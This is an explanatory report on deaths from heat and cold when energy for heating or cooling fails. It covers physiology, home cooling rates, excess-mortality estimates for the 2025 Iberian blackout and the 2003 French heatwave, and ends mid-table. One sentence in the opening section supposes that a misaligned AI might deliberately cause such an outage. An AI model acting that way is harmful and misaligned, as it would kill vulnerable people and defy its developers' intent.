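# Deaths from heat and cold when energy for heating and cooling fails

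## How loss of heating or cooling kills

Many people rely on electricity, gas, heating oil or district heating (hot water that a central plant pipes to many buildings) to keep their homes warmer or cooler than the outdoors. When the supply stops, homes drift towards the outdoor temperature over hours or days, and some of the people in them die. Storms, grid failures and war have all caused such outages. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might one day cause one on purpose. Whatever the cause, the question is who would die and where.

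Most of the deaths would be from heart attacks, strokes, kidney failure and pneumonia, which also kill people on ordinary days, so the role of heat or cold is easy to miss. The term "exposure death" therefore covers any death that heat or cold causes or hastens, whether or not the death certificate lists either one.

### How heat kills

The body sheds heat by sending more blood to the skin and by sweating. In severe heat, blood flow to the skin can reach 6 to 8 litres a minute, according to the review *The health effects of extreme heat*. Once the air is about as warm as the skin, sweating is almost the only way to lose heat. Sweat cools the body only when it evaporates, and it evaporates slowly in damp air. The same review reports that above roughly 75% humidity, sweat no longer evaporates effectively. A person who gains heat faster than the body can shed it is under "uncompensable" heat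 stress, and their core temperature rises for as long as the conditions last. In conditions just past the point where heat stress becomes uncompensable, core temperature would take about three to ten hours to reach the heat-stroke range, according to laboratory studies reported by Stanford University (2026).

Climate researchers long placed the limit of survival at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for six hours. Wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in given air, so it combines heat and humidity in one number. The 35 °C rule assumes a body that can sweat without limit. Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, dropped that assumption. They modelled the heat balance of younger women and of women over 65, gave the older group a lower sweat rate, and asked which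 steady conditions would lift core temperature from 37 °C to 43 °C, at which death is almost certain. For people indoors or in shade, six hours at the following air temperatures would do it:

| Relative humidity | Young adult | Adult over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2 °C | 46.4 °C |
| 25% | 49.9 °C | 45.4 °C |
| 50% | 43.3 °C | 42.1 °C |
| 75% | 38.0 °C | 37.4 °C |
| 90% | 35.6 °C | 35.2 °C |

Age matters most in dry heat, where survival depends on how much a person can sweat. In humid heat, the air limits how much sweat can evaporate, so the two columns are nearly the same. All these figures are for death within six hours, so heat becomes dangerous well below them. When a power cut stops the fans, indoor air becomes still. In one example from *How hot is too hot for people?*, a healthy young adult indoors, in nearly still air at 50% humidity, reaches the limit of heat tolerance at about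 39.5 °C.

Heatwaves have already crossed the revised limits. The University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) describes a study of six, from Seville in 2003 to Mecca and Bangkok in 2024. All six passed the survival threshold for older people in full sun, though none reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026) reports that Larkana, Pakistan, and Phoenix, Arizona, had periods that older people could not have survived even in shade.

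In heat stroke, organs lose blood supply, heat damages cells directly, inflammation spreads, clots form throughout the small vessels and muscle breaks down. Without rapid cooling, the organs fail together. But Vanos and colleagues stress that heat stroke accounts for only a fraction of heat deaths. Cardiovascular collapse and kidney failure, they write, are also common causes. Both begin with the body's defences against heat. Sending litres of blood to the skin makes the heart pump harder, and sweating drains the water and salt that maintain blood volume and kidney function. Dehydration also thickens the blood, and Keatinge (2002), in *Winter mortality and its causes*, attributed some of the heart attacks and strokes that follow hot days to this thickening.

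Heat kills quickly, mostly within one to three days. The body needs nights to recover, but in a home without cooling it may get no relief. Arizona State University's *It's time to prepare for deadlier heat waves* (2026) describes hot nights as the main danger for people without air conditioning.

### How cold kills

Cold kills mostly through its effects on the blood vessels and lungs. Keatinge describes experiments in which researchers chilled volunteers just enough to make them shiver slightly. The vessels of the skin narrowed, and a litre or more of blood moved towards the centre of the body. The body reduced this surplus by removing salt and water from the blood, partly as urine. Red cells, platelets, cholesterol and the clotting protein fibrinogen became about 10% more concentrated, and the blood became about 20% more viscous. Protein C, which restrains clotting, did not become more concentrated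 because it is small enough to leak out through the capillary walls. These changes do little harm to a young adult, but in an older person with arteries roughened by fatty deposits, they can start a clot that blocks an artery supplying the heart.

Narrowed blood vessels also raise blood pressure. *Cold exposure and the cardiovascular system* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of people with hypertension in which each 1 °C fall in the surrounding temperature raised systolic pressure by an average of 0.96 mmHg within a day. If the relationship were linear, which is a large assumption, a bedroom cooling from 20 °C to 5 °C would raise systolic pressure by about 14 mmHg. The effect begins within an hour and can last a day and a half.

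Cold kills more slowly through infection. Cold air weakens the defences of the upper airway, and people who crowd into the one warm room infect each other. Hanna Serova, a general practitioner in Kyiv, says in the Kyiv Independent's *The hidden health impact of Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy grid* (2026) that viruses and bacteria cause the illness and that prolonged cold creates the conditions for it.

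According to Keatinge, hypothermia, the cooling of the body's core, causes very few cold deaths in developed countries. He was writing about populations whose heating worked. In homes that have fallen below freezing, hypothermia should cause a larger share of cold deaths, especially among people who cannot get up, dress or call for help.

Deaths from cold are delayed much longer than deaths from heat. *Early increases in ischaemic heart disease mortality dissociated from and later changes* (Donaldson and Keatinge, 1997) covers 17 years of daily deaths among people over 50 in south-east England. After a cold day between 0 and 15 °C, deaths from coronary heart disease peaked at three days, stroke deaths at four and respiratory deaths at twelve. Total deaths did not return to normal for about 40 days. Each degree of extra cold, lasting one day, caused 2.87 more deaths per million people over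 50. *District-level analysis of temperature-related excess mortality in the Netherlands* reports that the effect of cold largely disappeared when deaths were counted over only three days. A short winter outage could therefore keep causing deaths for weeks after the heating came back.

Xiao, Ma and Shi (2026), in *Environmental cold exposure and cardiovascular mortality*, regard the mechanisms by which cold is thought to kill as plausible but unproven as the cause of deaths across whole populations, because most of the experiments were short and controlled. Researchers also disagree about where people get cold. Keatinge thought that outdoor exposure had become the main cause of Britain's winter deaths, because elderly residents of fully heated housing, who spent much time outside, had as large a winter rise in mortality as other old people. But he also reported that, in a survey across Europe,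 warm homes and warm outdoor clothing each protected people independently.

In its housing guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) gives 18 °C as a safe minimum indoor temperature in the cold season and suggests that older people, children and the chronically ill may need more. It made this a strong recommendation, while acknowledging that the evidence does not establish the exact temperature at which harm begins. All six studies of indoor temperature and blood pressure found higher blood pressure in colder rooms. Evidence on deaths is more limited, though a New Zealand study found lower mortality among people with a history of heart disease if their homes were insulated. Danger does not begin abruptly below 18 °C, and a healthy adult in a coat can tolerate 14 °C for days.

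### Who is most at risk

Age affects the risk of dying from heat more than any other factor. Older people start sweating later and sweat less, send less blood to the skin, and have less reserve in the heart and kidneys, according to the review *New horizons in adaptive capacity and heat-related health in older people*. Based on figures in *Heat exhaustion, domestic heat exposure and socioeconomic disparities among older adults*, Germany's heat death rate in 2023 was 1.3 per 100,000 among people under 65, about 13 among those aged 65 to 79, and 110 among the oldest group.

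Heart, lung and kidney disease, diabetes and dementia add to the risk. So do common medicines such as diuretics, beta-blockers, antipsychotics and antidepressants, which can impair sweating, upset fluid balance or make a person less aware of the danger, according to *Climate Change and Heat-related Illness in Older Adults*. Isolation also adds to the risk, because an old person alone in a hot or cold flat may not notice the change in time and has nobody else there to notice it. When extreme heat killed 619 people in British Columbia within a week in 2021, most of the dead were old, ill or isolated, as *Impact of symptomatic comorbidities on heatstroke outcomes* reports.

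Cold can raise death rates more where winters are mild than where they are harsh. The Eurowinter survey of eight European regions, which Xiao and colleagues include in their review, found that deaths rose by 2.15% in Athens for each degree below 18 °C, against 0.27% in southern Finland. WHO attributes this partly to housing, since countries with mild winters often have homes that leak heat. Xiao and colleagues warn against ranking regions by vulnerability, because studies define cold differently and because wealth, housing and health care vary together. Still, Finland's advantage rests on insulation, clothing and heating, and an outage removes only the heating. Heat deaths also vary by region, and Keatinge noted that they begin at much lower temperatures in northern Finland than in Athens.

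### How fast a home cools

A simple formula describes an unheated building:

T_in(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) · e^(−t/τ)

T_in is the indoor temperature after t hours, T_0 the indoor temperature when the heating stopped, and T_out the outdoor temperature, which the formula treats as constant. τ (tau) is the thermal time constant, the number of hours a building takes to lose about 63% of its temperature difference from outdoors. It equals the heat the building stores per degree divided by the rate at which it leaks heat per degree, so thick masonry, good insulation and draught-proofing lengthen it.

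Take a home at 20 °C when it is −10 °C outside. The difference at the start is 30 °C.

| Time since heating stopped | τ = 100 hours | τ = 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 16.6 °C | 10.1 °C |
| 1 day | 13.6 °C | 3.5 °C |
| 2 days | 8.6 °C | −3.9 °C |
| 3 days | 4.6 °C | −7.3 °C |

The slow-cooling home falls below the WHO's 18 °C minimum after about seven hours and the fast-cooling one after about two, a difference that hardly matters to most people. It matters more that the slow-cooling home takes four and a half days to reach freezing point and the fast-cooling one takes 33 hours. In the same weather and outage, people in the first home have time to wait for repairs or find somewhere to go, while people in the second may have a single night.

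The formula also applies when cooling fails. If the homes start at 24 °C and the outdoor temperature averages 35 °C, the slow home reaches about 26 °C after one day and the fast home 30 °C. After three days, they reach about 30 °C and 34 °C.

This calculation leaves out body heat, sun and wind. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts. In a home that loses 150 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, two people can keep the temperature only about 1.3 °C above the outdoor level. In a single closed room that loses 30 watts per degree, they can keep it almost 7 °C above, which is why families in unheated homes move into one room. Sunlight through windows helps in winter, but in summer it can heat a home well above the outdoor temperature. Wind forces cold air through gaps, which in effect shortens τ.

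### Counting the dead

Officials usually count deaths from heat and cold using death certificates on which a doctor or coroner has written heat stroke or hypothermia. They would count someone who died with a core temperature of 42 °C, but would miss someone who died of a heart attack in a hot bedroom unless the certifier mentioned the heat.

The other method is to estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above what one would expect for that place and time of year. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) did this for the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. They trained statistical models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, allowing for temperature, season, public holidays and COVID-19. They then used the models to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout, and subtracted the prediction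 from the actual number. Spain had seven confirmed deaths, but the estimated excess over three days was 167, with a plausible range from 28 to 300.

That range shows the weakness of the method. Deaths vary from day to day by chance, so a small toll, such as a few dozen deaths in a large country, may be undetectable. The excess also includes deaths that the outage caused in other ways, such as carbon monoxide from a generator, a stopped oxygen machine or a late ambulance. It can therefore be higher than the true number of exposure deaths, while the count from death certificates is nearly always too low.

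Epidemiologists isolate the effect of temperature by fitting an exposure-response curve, which shows the relative risk of death at each outdoor temperature, meaning the risk divided by that at the safest temperature. Gasparrini, Guo and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature* to analyze 74 million deaths in 384 places across 13 countries. Risk rose slowly and steadily as days grew colder than the safest temperature for each place, and steeply as they grew hotter. Cold accounted for 7.29% of all deaths and heat for 0.42%, mainly because most days are colder than the safest temperature. Extreme cold and heat together accounted for 0.86% of deaths.

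The American part of that estimate attributes 0.35% of deaths to heat, which would be almost 9,000 of the roughly 2.5 million deaths a year. Death certificates directly attributed about 700 deaths a year to heat between 2004 and 2018, a figure quoted in *Heat exposure and cardiovascular risk factors among migrant and seasonal farmworkers*. The estimate is about 13 times the certificate count, but this ratio is rough because the periods differ and the estimate comes from cities. Texas had a similar dispute after its 2021 freeze, when estimates of excess deaths were well above the state's own count. Kyiv's official count of deaths from the cold in early 2026 is zero.

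These curves relate deaths to outdoor temperature in populations whose heating or air conditioning mostly worked. They do not distinguish a −10 °C day with warm radiators from a −10 °C day without them. For a blackout, they are a fair guide to which illnesses and age groups account for most deaths, but a poor guide to how many people die.

Estimates of excess mortality also depend on how long deaths are counted. Some people who die in a heatwave were so frail that they would have died within days or weeks anyway, so the number of deaths afterwards dips below normal. Epidemiologists call this mortality displacement. If an outage adds 100 deaths in its first week and the following three weeks bring 40 fewer than expected, a one-week count gives 100 excess deaths and a four-week count gives 60. Both are correct, but the four-week count leaves out deaths that came only a few weeks early.

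Estimates vary widely of how many heat deaths are among people who would soon have died anyway. *Clarifying life lost due to cold and heat* (Rehill, Armstrong and Wilkinson, 2015) cites one study that put the share at 70% in 15 European cities and another that put it below 10% in France in 2003. The share also varies by place. *The health effects of hotter summers and heat waves in the population* summarises a comparison in which London's excess deaths from heat had cancelled out by the eleventh day, while Delhi's excess lasted three weeks, apparently because heat there also killed children and others who were not close to death.

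Evidence suggests that most people killed by cold would otherwise have lived at least another six months. Rehill and colleagues compared whole years in London from 1949 to 2006, reasoning that if cold only brought deaths forward by a few weeks, cold years would have no more deaths than mild ones. They found 2.3% more deaths for each extra degree of cold. Their result for heat was too imprecise to support a conclusion. A later international study, *Longer-term impact of high and low temperature on mortality*, estimated that most deaths from either heat or cold shortened life by at least a year. Deaths need to be counted for longer after a cold outage than after a hot one, because a one-week count includes most heat deaths but misses many of the respiratory deaths caused by cold.

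Rates from here on are deaths per 100,000 people exposed, so that cities and countries can be compared. The exposed are those who went through the heat or cold without working heating or cooling. For scale, Keatinge's 40,000 cold deaths a year in Britain come to about 68 per 100,000 residents. WHO estimates 12.8 winter deaths per 100,000 due specifically to cold housing in 11 European countries. The heat in British Columbia killed about 12 per 100,000 of the province's people in one week. That rate includes people with air conditioning, so the rate among those without it must have been higher. Likewise, a citywide death rate understates the rate among exposed people when an outage reached only part of the city.

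## Spain and Portugal, 2025: a blackout in mild weather

An outage during a heatwave or a freeze kills people in several ways, and an excess mortality estimate includes all of these deaths. Knowing how many people a blackout kills when homes stay comfortable helps to judge how many of the deaths heat or cold caused. The closest thing to a control case is the power cut of 28 April 2025, which hit mainland Spain and Portugal, home to about 55 million people, on a mild spring day.

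The power failed at 12:33 Spanish time. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The usual figure of ten hours for the length of the outage is a rough average. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), announced at about 17:00 that parts of ten regions, including Catalonia, Galicia and Andalusia, had power again. Other areas waited until the next morning. In Portugal, about half the population had electricity by late evening and the rest got it back overnight.

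April was warm, with a second warm spell from the 23rd to the end of the month, according to *Abril de 2025, un mes más cálido y lluvioso de lo normal* (2025), a summary from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO. The forecast for the day of the blackout, published by ECOticias (2025), was 28 °C in Ourense, 30 to 31 °C in Seville and more than 20 °C in many other regions. Madrid was cooler, and the highest April temperature at its Retiro weather station was 26.8 °C, three days before the blackout, according to AEMET's *Avance climatológico mensual abril 2025 en la Comunidad de Madrid* (2025).

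Ten hours at these outdoor temperatures could do little harm to people indoors. By the cooling formula in the previous section, a home that starts at 22 °C and has a short thermal time constant of 30 hours would cool to about 20 °C in that time if the outdoor temperature averaged 15 °C, or warm to about 24 °C if it averaged 28 °C.

### The deaths that officials counted

None of the deaths on the official lists came from heat or cold. Xinhua's *Power outage causes 7 deaths in Spain* (2025) describes the seven in Spain, written while the authorities were still investigating. A couple aged 81 and 77 and their 56-year-old son died in Taboadela, Galicia, apparently of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator. RTÉ reported that one of them had been using it to power an oxygen machine. A 52-year-old man died in a Madrid apartment fire that a candle seems to have started. The other three were men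 aged 59, 80 and 86, all in Galicia, whose deaths Xinhua calls indirectly linked to the outage.

Portugal had one death, a 77-year-old woman on a ventilator at home. According to Portugal Resident's *77-year-old woman on ventilator died during blackout*, the machine switched to its battery when the power failed at 11:33 Portuguese time. Shortly before 16:00 her daughter saw that the battery was nearly empty and called for help. First responders took more than half an hour to arrive, and by then the battery had run out and the woman's heart had stopped.

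The list of deaths varies by source. An early count of five in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) left out the three Galician men and included a woman in Valencia whose oxygen machine had failed. Together, the two lists give eight deaths in Spain, and Spanish media later counted ten. According to Tribuna de Valladolid's *La Junta asegura que el apagón "no tuvo nada que ver"* (2025), the regional health minister of Castile and León investigated the death of a patient with a respirator and concluded that it had merely coincided with the blackout.

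People who died after delayed care are unlikely to appear on lists of deaths from the blackout. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) collected reports from ambulance services across the country. Failed traffic lights slowed ambulances. Mobile networks lost coverage as base-station batteries ran down, and in some areas calls to 112, the emergency number, would not connect. Asturias, in the north, received slightly fewer emergency calls than usual, possibly because people could not get through. Home oxygen concentrators usually have no battery, and portable ones last two to eight hours, so many patients went to hospital just to plug in. No Spanish ambulance service had a contingency plan for a blackout.

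### Estimating the excess

To estimate these hidden deaths, Konstantinoudis and Riou used daily deaths from all causes in 22 regions of the two countries, split by sex and into three age groups. Their model treats each day's deaths as scattered by chance around an expected rate, which it builds up as follows:

log(expected death rate) = baseline + public holiday + temperature over the past 21 days + region + day of the week + week of the year + long-term trend

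They tried three versions of the long-term trend and chose the one that forecast deaths best. They fitted each version to deaths from 2010 to 2024 and predicted the first week of 2025, then added that week to the data and predicted the second, and so on until 27 April. They left out weeks in which either country had more than 100 confirmed COVID-19 deaths. The best version then predicted deaths in the week of the blackout, which gave the excess deaths below. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, meaning the model gives a 95% probability that the true figure lies inside.

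| Period | Spain, everyone | Spain, women over 84 | Portugal, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April only | +14 (−59 to 80) | +22 (−17 to 54) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| 28 to 30 April | +167 (28 to 300) | +98 (21 to 167) | +6 (−65 to 73) |
| 28 April to 4 May | +72 (−202 to 319) | +124 (−37 to 265) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

Spain's 167 excess deaths over three days are about 24 times its official count, and women over 84 account for more than half of them. Konstantinoudis and Riou report the excess as a 2.4% rise in deaths, which looks like an error. A 2.4% rise would imply about 7,000 expected deaths in three days, but the normal number for the season is about 3,500, so the rise is closer to 4.8%.

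An earlier estimate came from Spain's monitoring system, MoMo, which collects death notices from civil registries and compares them with a statistical forecast. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the blackout, then 84 more than expected on 29 April and 83 more on 30 April. The three-day excess was 147, with an interval from −35 to 330. Konstantinoudis and Riou criticise the study for reporting no test of the model's forecasts, ignoring correlation between neighbouring regions and dropping the pandemic years altogether. The two studies' totals are close, as are their figures for women, at 125 and 139. Both teams counted the same Spanish deaths, so this agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent data would be.

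The two teams disagree about which age groups had the extra deaths. García-García and colleagues found most of them among people aged 65 to 84, with an estimate of 94 and an interval from 63 to 125. That interval is too narrow, because they expected 1,359 deaths in this age group over the three days, and chance alone would move a count of that size by about 70 in either direction. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate 50 extra deaths in the same group, with an interval from −38 to 140. Neither study had data on causes of death, which might have settled the disagreement.

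### Chance, late reporting or deaths brought forward

The excess deaths in Spain might have been due to chance. García-García and colleagues tested this by calculating the three-day excess for every day from 15 April to 11 May in six years, 162 days in all. The blackout had the twelfth-largest excess, so eleven days without a blackout had a larger one. The interval for Spain in the later study, by Konstantinoudis and Riou, does exclude zero, but it is one of 72 they calculated, for two countries, three periods and twelve groups of people. Even if the blackout had killed nobody, three or four of the 72 would be expected to exclude zero, and six do. Four of the six are for overlapping Spanish groups in the same three days, one is an increase among Portuguese men under 65, and one is a fall in deaths among the oldest Portuguese on the day of the blackout, which cannot plausibly be attributed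 to the power cut.

Neither team could check whether more people died where the power was off for longer, because nobody has published restoration times for each area. The regional results are hard to interpret without those times. On the day of the blackout, Spain's excess deaths appeared only in Galicia and Andalusia, and Red Eléctrica named both among the regions where power first began to return.

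The timing is also odd, because almost all the excess deaths fell on 29 and 30 April, when most people had electricity again, whereas a failed ventilator or a candle fire kills at once. Konstantinoudis and Riou leave open whether people died on the 28th but were recorded under a later date. This could well have happened in some cases, since the Civil Guard found the Taboadela family only on Tuesday the 29th. The blackout also interrupted death notices to MoMo for a few days, although García-García and colleagues say this did not affect the final counts. But late recording only moves deaths from one day to another, so it might explain why the 28th shows little excess but cannot explain the 167 excess deaths over the three days together. In Portugal it may account for the whole pattern, a dip on the first day and a similar rise over the next two.

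Other deaths could have occurred days later. A patient who reached hospital too late on Monday evening, or who missed dialysis, might not have died until Wednesday.

Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mortality displacement explains the weaker result over seven days. García-García and colleagues also saw fewer deaths than expected after 30 April. If displacement explained the whole drop from 167 to 72 excess deaths, more than half of the victims would have lost only a few days of life. The breakdown by age does not fit this well. Displacement should lower deaths in the same age group that had the spike, but among people over 84 the excess rose from 99 after three days to 127 after seven. The drop came from younger people. Among those aged 65 to 84, an excess of 50 became a deficit of 26, and among those under 65, an excess of 18 became a deficit of 36. Few people under 65 are so frail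 that a ten-hour power cut would hasten their deaths by two days, so much of the dip is probably noise.

The seven-day figure is a weak test because its interval extends about 260 deaths either side of the estimate. Even if all 167 victims would otherwise have lived for years, the interval would still have included zero.

Portugal's result is just as easy to over-read, because the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as Spain's. If the blackout had raised deaths per person as much as in Spain, Portugal would have had about 40 extra deaths in three days, and its interval runs from −65 to 73. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that Portugal's more centralised care for old people may have protected them. But in *When the lights went out*, Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped run the response, describe a health service in no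 better shape than Spain's. The 112 line went down for a time, the emergency services' radio network failed, and the civil protection authority took nearly five hours to find out how much generator fuel the hospitals had.

The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than officials counted. There are plausible ways it could have done so, and the excess deaths occurred exactly when one would expect them. The number it killed is much less certain, and a few dozen deaths would fit the evidence about as well as 167.

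### A rate for blackouts without heat or cold

Across Spain's population of 48.6 million, the rate is 0.34 excess deaths per 100,000 people. The blackout was confined to the mainland, where about 44 million people live, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. Using the mainland population raises the rate to 0.38. A round figure of 0.35 is precise enough, given that the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.65.

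Adnkronos' *Heat, Spain, ‘212 deaths since Sunday’* (2026) reports that a record heatwave in June 2026 killed at least 212 people in Spain in four days. That is 53 a day with the electricity working, against 56 a day for the three days from the start of the blackout. Reuters' *Spain attributes over 1,000 excess deaths to heat in second-hottest June ever* (2026) reports that MoMo attributed 1,029 deaths to heat that month, or about 2.1 per 100,000 people. The comparison is loose because MoMo derives its heat deaths from a model of temperature. Even so, a short blackout in mild weather may have been about as deadly per day as severe heat in a country used to heat.

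The rate is most useful for estimating exposure deaths in other blackouts, by subtracting it from the death rate of an outage in extreme weather. Suppose a ten-hour outage in a heatwave led to 3.5 excess deaths per 100,000. The Iberian figure suggests that about a tenth of them would have happened in any weather, through failed oxygen machines, late ambulances, fires and fumes, and that the rest were exposure deaths. This estimate cannot be exact, because more people would die of carbon monoxide in a cold outage than in April, from burning fuel indoors to keep warm, and in extreme heat the ambulances would already be busy. Konstantinoudis and Riou think the mild weather may explain why deaths rose less than after the power cuts of 2003 in New York and 2019 in Tokyo, though the places and the outages also differed in other ways.

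Multiplying the rate by the length of a longer outage would not give a reliable estimate. A week at the Iberian pace would kill about 6 people per 100,000, but there is no reason to expect the pace to stay constant. People who depend on oxygen machines are in danger within hours, and after a day most will have reached a hospital, found a cylinder or died. Other dangers grow with time. In Portugal, failed water pumps stopped haemodialysis in some hospitals, and most dialysis patients can miss one session but not several. Health centres without generators had to move vaccines and medicines elsewhere to keep them cold, in one case to a supermarket's refrigerators. Hospitals run on diesel once the grid fails, and by 16:30, five hours into the blackout, major Portuguese hospitals were reporting dangerously low fuel. One of Lisbon's largest maternity hospitals got down to an hour's supply. Power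 returned before the hospitals ran out, so the Iberian figures include none of the deaths that would have followed.

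## Western Europe, 2003: extreme heat in homes without cooling

The electricity stayed on in Western Europe during the extreme heat of August 2003, but few homes had air conditioning. The deaths in those homes are a guide to what happens in air-conditioned homes when an outage stops the cooling. They probably understate the toll of an outage, because people in 2003 still had fans, refrigerators, lifts and telephones, and hospitals did not also have to cope with a power cut.

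The heat strained the power supply. García-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2010) write in *A Review of the European Summer Heat Wave of 2003* that most French nuclear plants overheated, leading to "interruptions of power". They list this among economic losses, alongside a rise in electricity prices, and attribute no deaths to it. France had no general blackout that August.

### Two weeks in France

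On 1 August the average maximum temperature in French cities was about 25 °C, normal for the season. It reached 37 °C by the 5th and stayed at 36 to 37 °C until the 13th. The health minister asked two epidemiologists, Hémon and Jougla, to count the dead. Five weeks later their report, *Surmortalité liée à la canicule d'août 2003* (2003), gave him a daily count of deaths above the level of previous years.

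| Date | Excess deaths that day | Total since 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 286 | 428 |
| 8 August | 1,202 | 3,908 |
| 12 August | 2,197 | 10,606 |
| 13 August | about 2,000 | about 12,600 |
| 14 August | about 1,000 | about 13,600 |
| 20 August | about 0 | 14,802 |

About 1,340 people a day, give or take 150, would normally have died in France at that time of year. On 12 August, more than two and a half times that number died. Daily deaths began to fall on the 13th, as the heat broke, and were back to normal by the 19th.

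There were about 3,800 excess deaths in the first five days of the heatwave, 4 to 8 August, and about 8,700 in the next five, although the temperature hardly changed after the 5th. Part of the reason is that buildings warm slowly. By the formula in the first section, the indoor temperature of a home with a thermal time constant of 100 hours closes about 70% of the gap to the average outdoor temperature in five days and almost 90% in nine. Thick walls that protected people in the first week would therefore have given them little protection in the second.

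Callahan, Trok and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality*, tested whether a hot day kills more people when it follows another one. They fitted an ordinary exposure-response curve to French deaths from 1980 to 2002 and used it to predict August 2003. It gave 7,222 deaths, less than half of the 15,945 excess deaths they counted for the whole month. They then let the effect of each day's temperature depend on the day before:

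log(death rate) = f(today's temperature) + f(today's temperature) × g(yesterday's temperature) + local averages and weather controls

The full model also includes the temperatures of the five previous days. In the average French *département* (an administrative district), a day averaging 30 °C raised deaths by 76% if it followed a 20 °C day and by 136% if it followed another 30 °C day. The model predicted 14,957 deaths, with an interval from 13,350 to 16,810. It still underestimated deaths on the two worst days, perhaps because hospitals were overwhelmed while many staff were on holiday. Including ten previous days instead of five raises the prediction to 17,998. Several studies of other places have found little extra harm from hot days in a row. Even so, applying an ordinary curve to a long blackout in a heatwave risks missing half the deaths.

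The 24-hour average temperature across the country peaked at only 28.6 °C. The six-hour survival limits for older people in the first section are above 42 °C at humidities up to 50%, and the air in August 2003 was dry. Some rooms were much hotter than the national average, but most victims probably died of strain that built up over days in conditions they could have survived for an afternoon.

Deaths rose in every region, but by very different amounts. They more than doubled in the Paris region, which had a third of France's excess deaths, and in the neighbouring and much less urban Centre region. On the Mediterranean coast, where such temperatures are common in August, they rose by only 20 to 30%. The Paris region's 4,867 excess deaths were about 44 per 100,000 residents, compared with 25 for France as a whole. Since air conditioning was rare in French homes, these figures are close to the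 rates among people exposed to the heat without it. By comparison, the blackout in Spain killed about 0.35 per 100,000.

### Who died

Fouillet, Rey and colleagues (2006), in *Excess mortality related to the August 2003 heat wave in France*, later refined the count to 14,729 excess deaths for the period from 1 to 20 August. The rates below are their figures for each age group divided by that group's population.

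| Age | Excess deaths | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 67 | 0.2 |
| 35 to 54 | 639 | 4 |
| 55 to 64 | 615 | 10 |
| 65 to 74 | 1,676 | 33 |
| 75 to 84 | 4,558 | 130 |
| 85 and over | 7,173 | 650 |

Chance could explain the excess deaths among people under 35 but not those at older ages, which included almost 3,000 among people aged 35 to 74. Women made up nearly two-thirds of the dead, mainly because there are more very old women than very old men. But women were also at greater risk than men of the same age. From 55 on, their ratio of actual to expected deaths was about 15% higher. Among people aged 75 to 84, for example, deaths rose by about 70% for women and 50% for men.

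People who lived alone were at greater risk. Among people aged 55 to 74, deaths rose by 20% for the married, by about 50% for the widowed and divorced, and by 80% for those who had never married. Deaths in retirement homes rose by 91% despite their staff, compared with 74% among people at home. Public hospitals had the most excess deaths, 5,996, although some of those patients must have fallen ill in hot homes.

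Doctors gave heatstroke, hyperthermia or dehydration as the underlying cause in about 3,300 of the excess deaths, or 22%. Another 3,000 were recorded as diseases of the heart and circulation, and 1,365 as respiratory disease. Even in a disaster this visible, counting only the deaths certified as caused by heat or dehydration would have missed more than three-quarters of the toll.

### Top floors and old walls

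Santé publique France's *Study of Risk Factors for Death Among Older Adults Living at Home* (2004) matched each of 259 people who died between 8 and 13 August with a survivor of the same sex, age group and residential area. All had been living at home in Paris, the neighbouring Val-de-Marne, Orléans or Tours. The study reports odds ratios, which compare how common a circumstance was among the dead and among the survivors. Because only a small fraction of old people died in those six days, an odds ratio of 4 means roughly that the circumstance quadrupled the risk of death. Each ratio is adjusted for the other factors in the analysis.

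| Circumstance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Confined to a bed or chair | 9.6 |
| Psychiatric disorder | 5.0 |
| Old building without insulation | 4.8 |
| Bedroom directly under the roof | 4.1 |
| Not confined, but unable to wash or dress alone | 4.0 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 3.7 |
| Manual worker | 3.6 |
| Neurological disease | 3.5 |
| Each extra 1 °C of surface temperature within 200 metres | 1.8 |
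| Used some method of cooling | 0.32 |
| Wore lighter clothes | 0.22 |

Housing mattered about as much as heart disease. A room under the roof absorbs the sun's heat all day, and Callahan and colleagues note that many victims lived in small, badly ventilated flats under zinc roofs. The statistical model assumes that risks multiply, so an old person who slept under the roof of an uninsulated building would have had about 20 times the risk of a neighbour with neither disadvantage. With only 259 pairs, that combined figure is only a rough indication, and the separate figures also have wide margins of error.

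The last two rows are the hardest to interpret. Survivors could answer for themselves, but somebody else had to describe what the dead had worn and done. People who change their clothes and cool themselves are also fitter than people who cannot, and the adjustment for dependence may not remove the whole difference. *August 2003 Heat Wave in France* (Vandentorren, Bretin and colleagues, 2006), the journal version of the study, counts both simple techniques and devices as cooling. In a blackout, devices that need mains power would stop, but a wet cloth would still work for anyone able to fetch it. Immobility, already the largest risk in the table, is therefore even more dangerous when the lifts are out.

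### Counting the dead across Europe

The best-known figure for the whole continent, more than 70,000 excess deaths, comes from *Death toll exceeded 70,000 in Europe during the summer of 2003* (Robine, Cheung and colleagues, 2008). The paper compared daily deaths in 16 countries from June to September 2003 with the average for the same days in 1998 to 2002. The 12 countries that the heat affected had 71,449 excess deaths, though people often attribute this total to all 16. The other four were controls, and deaths there fell slightly.

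| Country | June | July | August | September | Summer total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5,274 | 4,318 | 9,713 | 783 | 20,089 |
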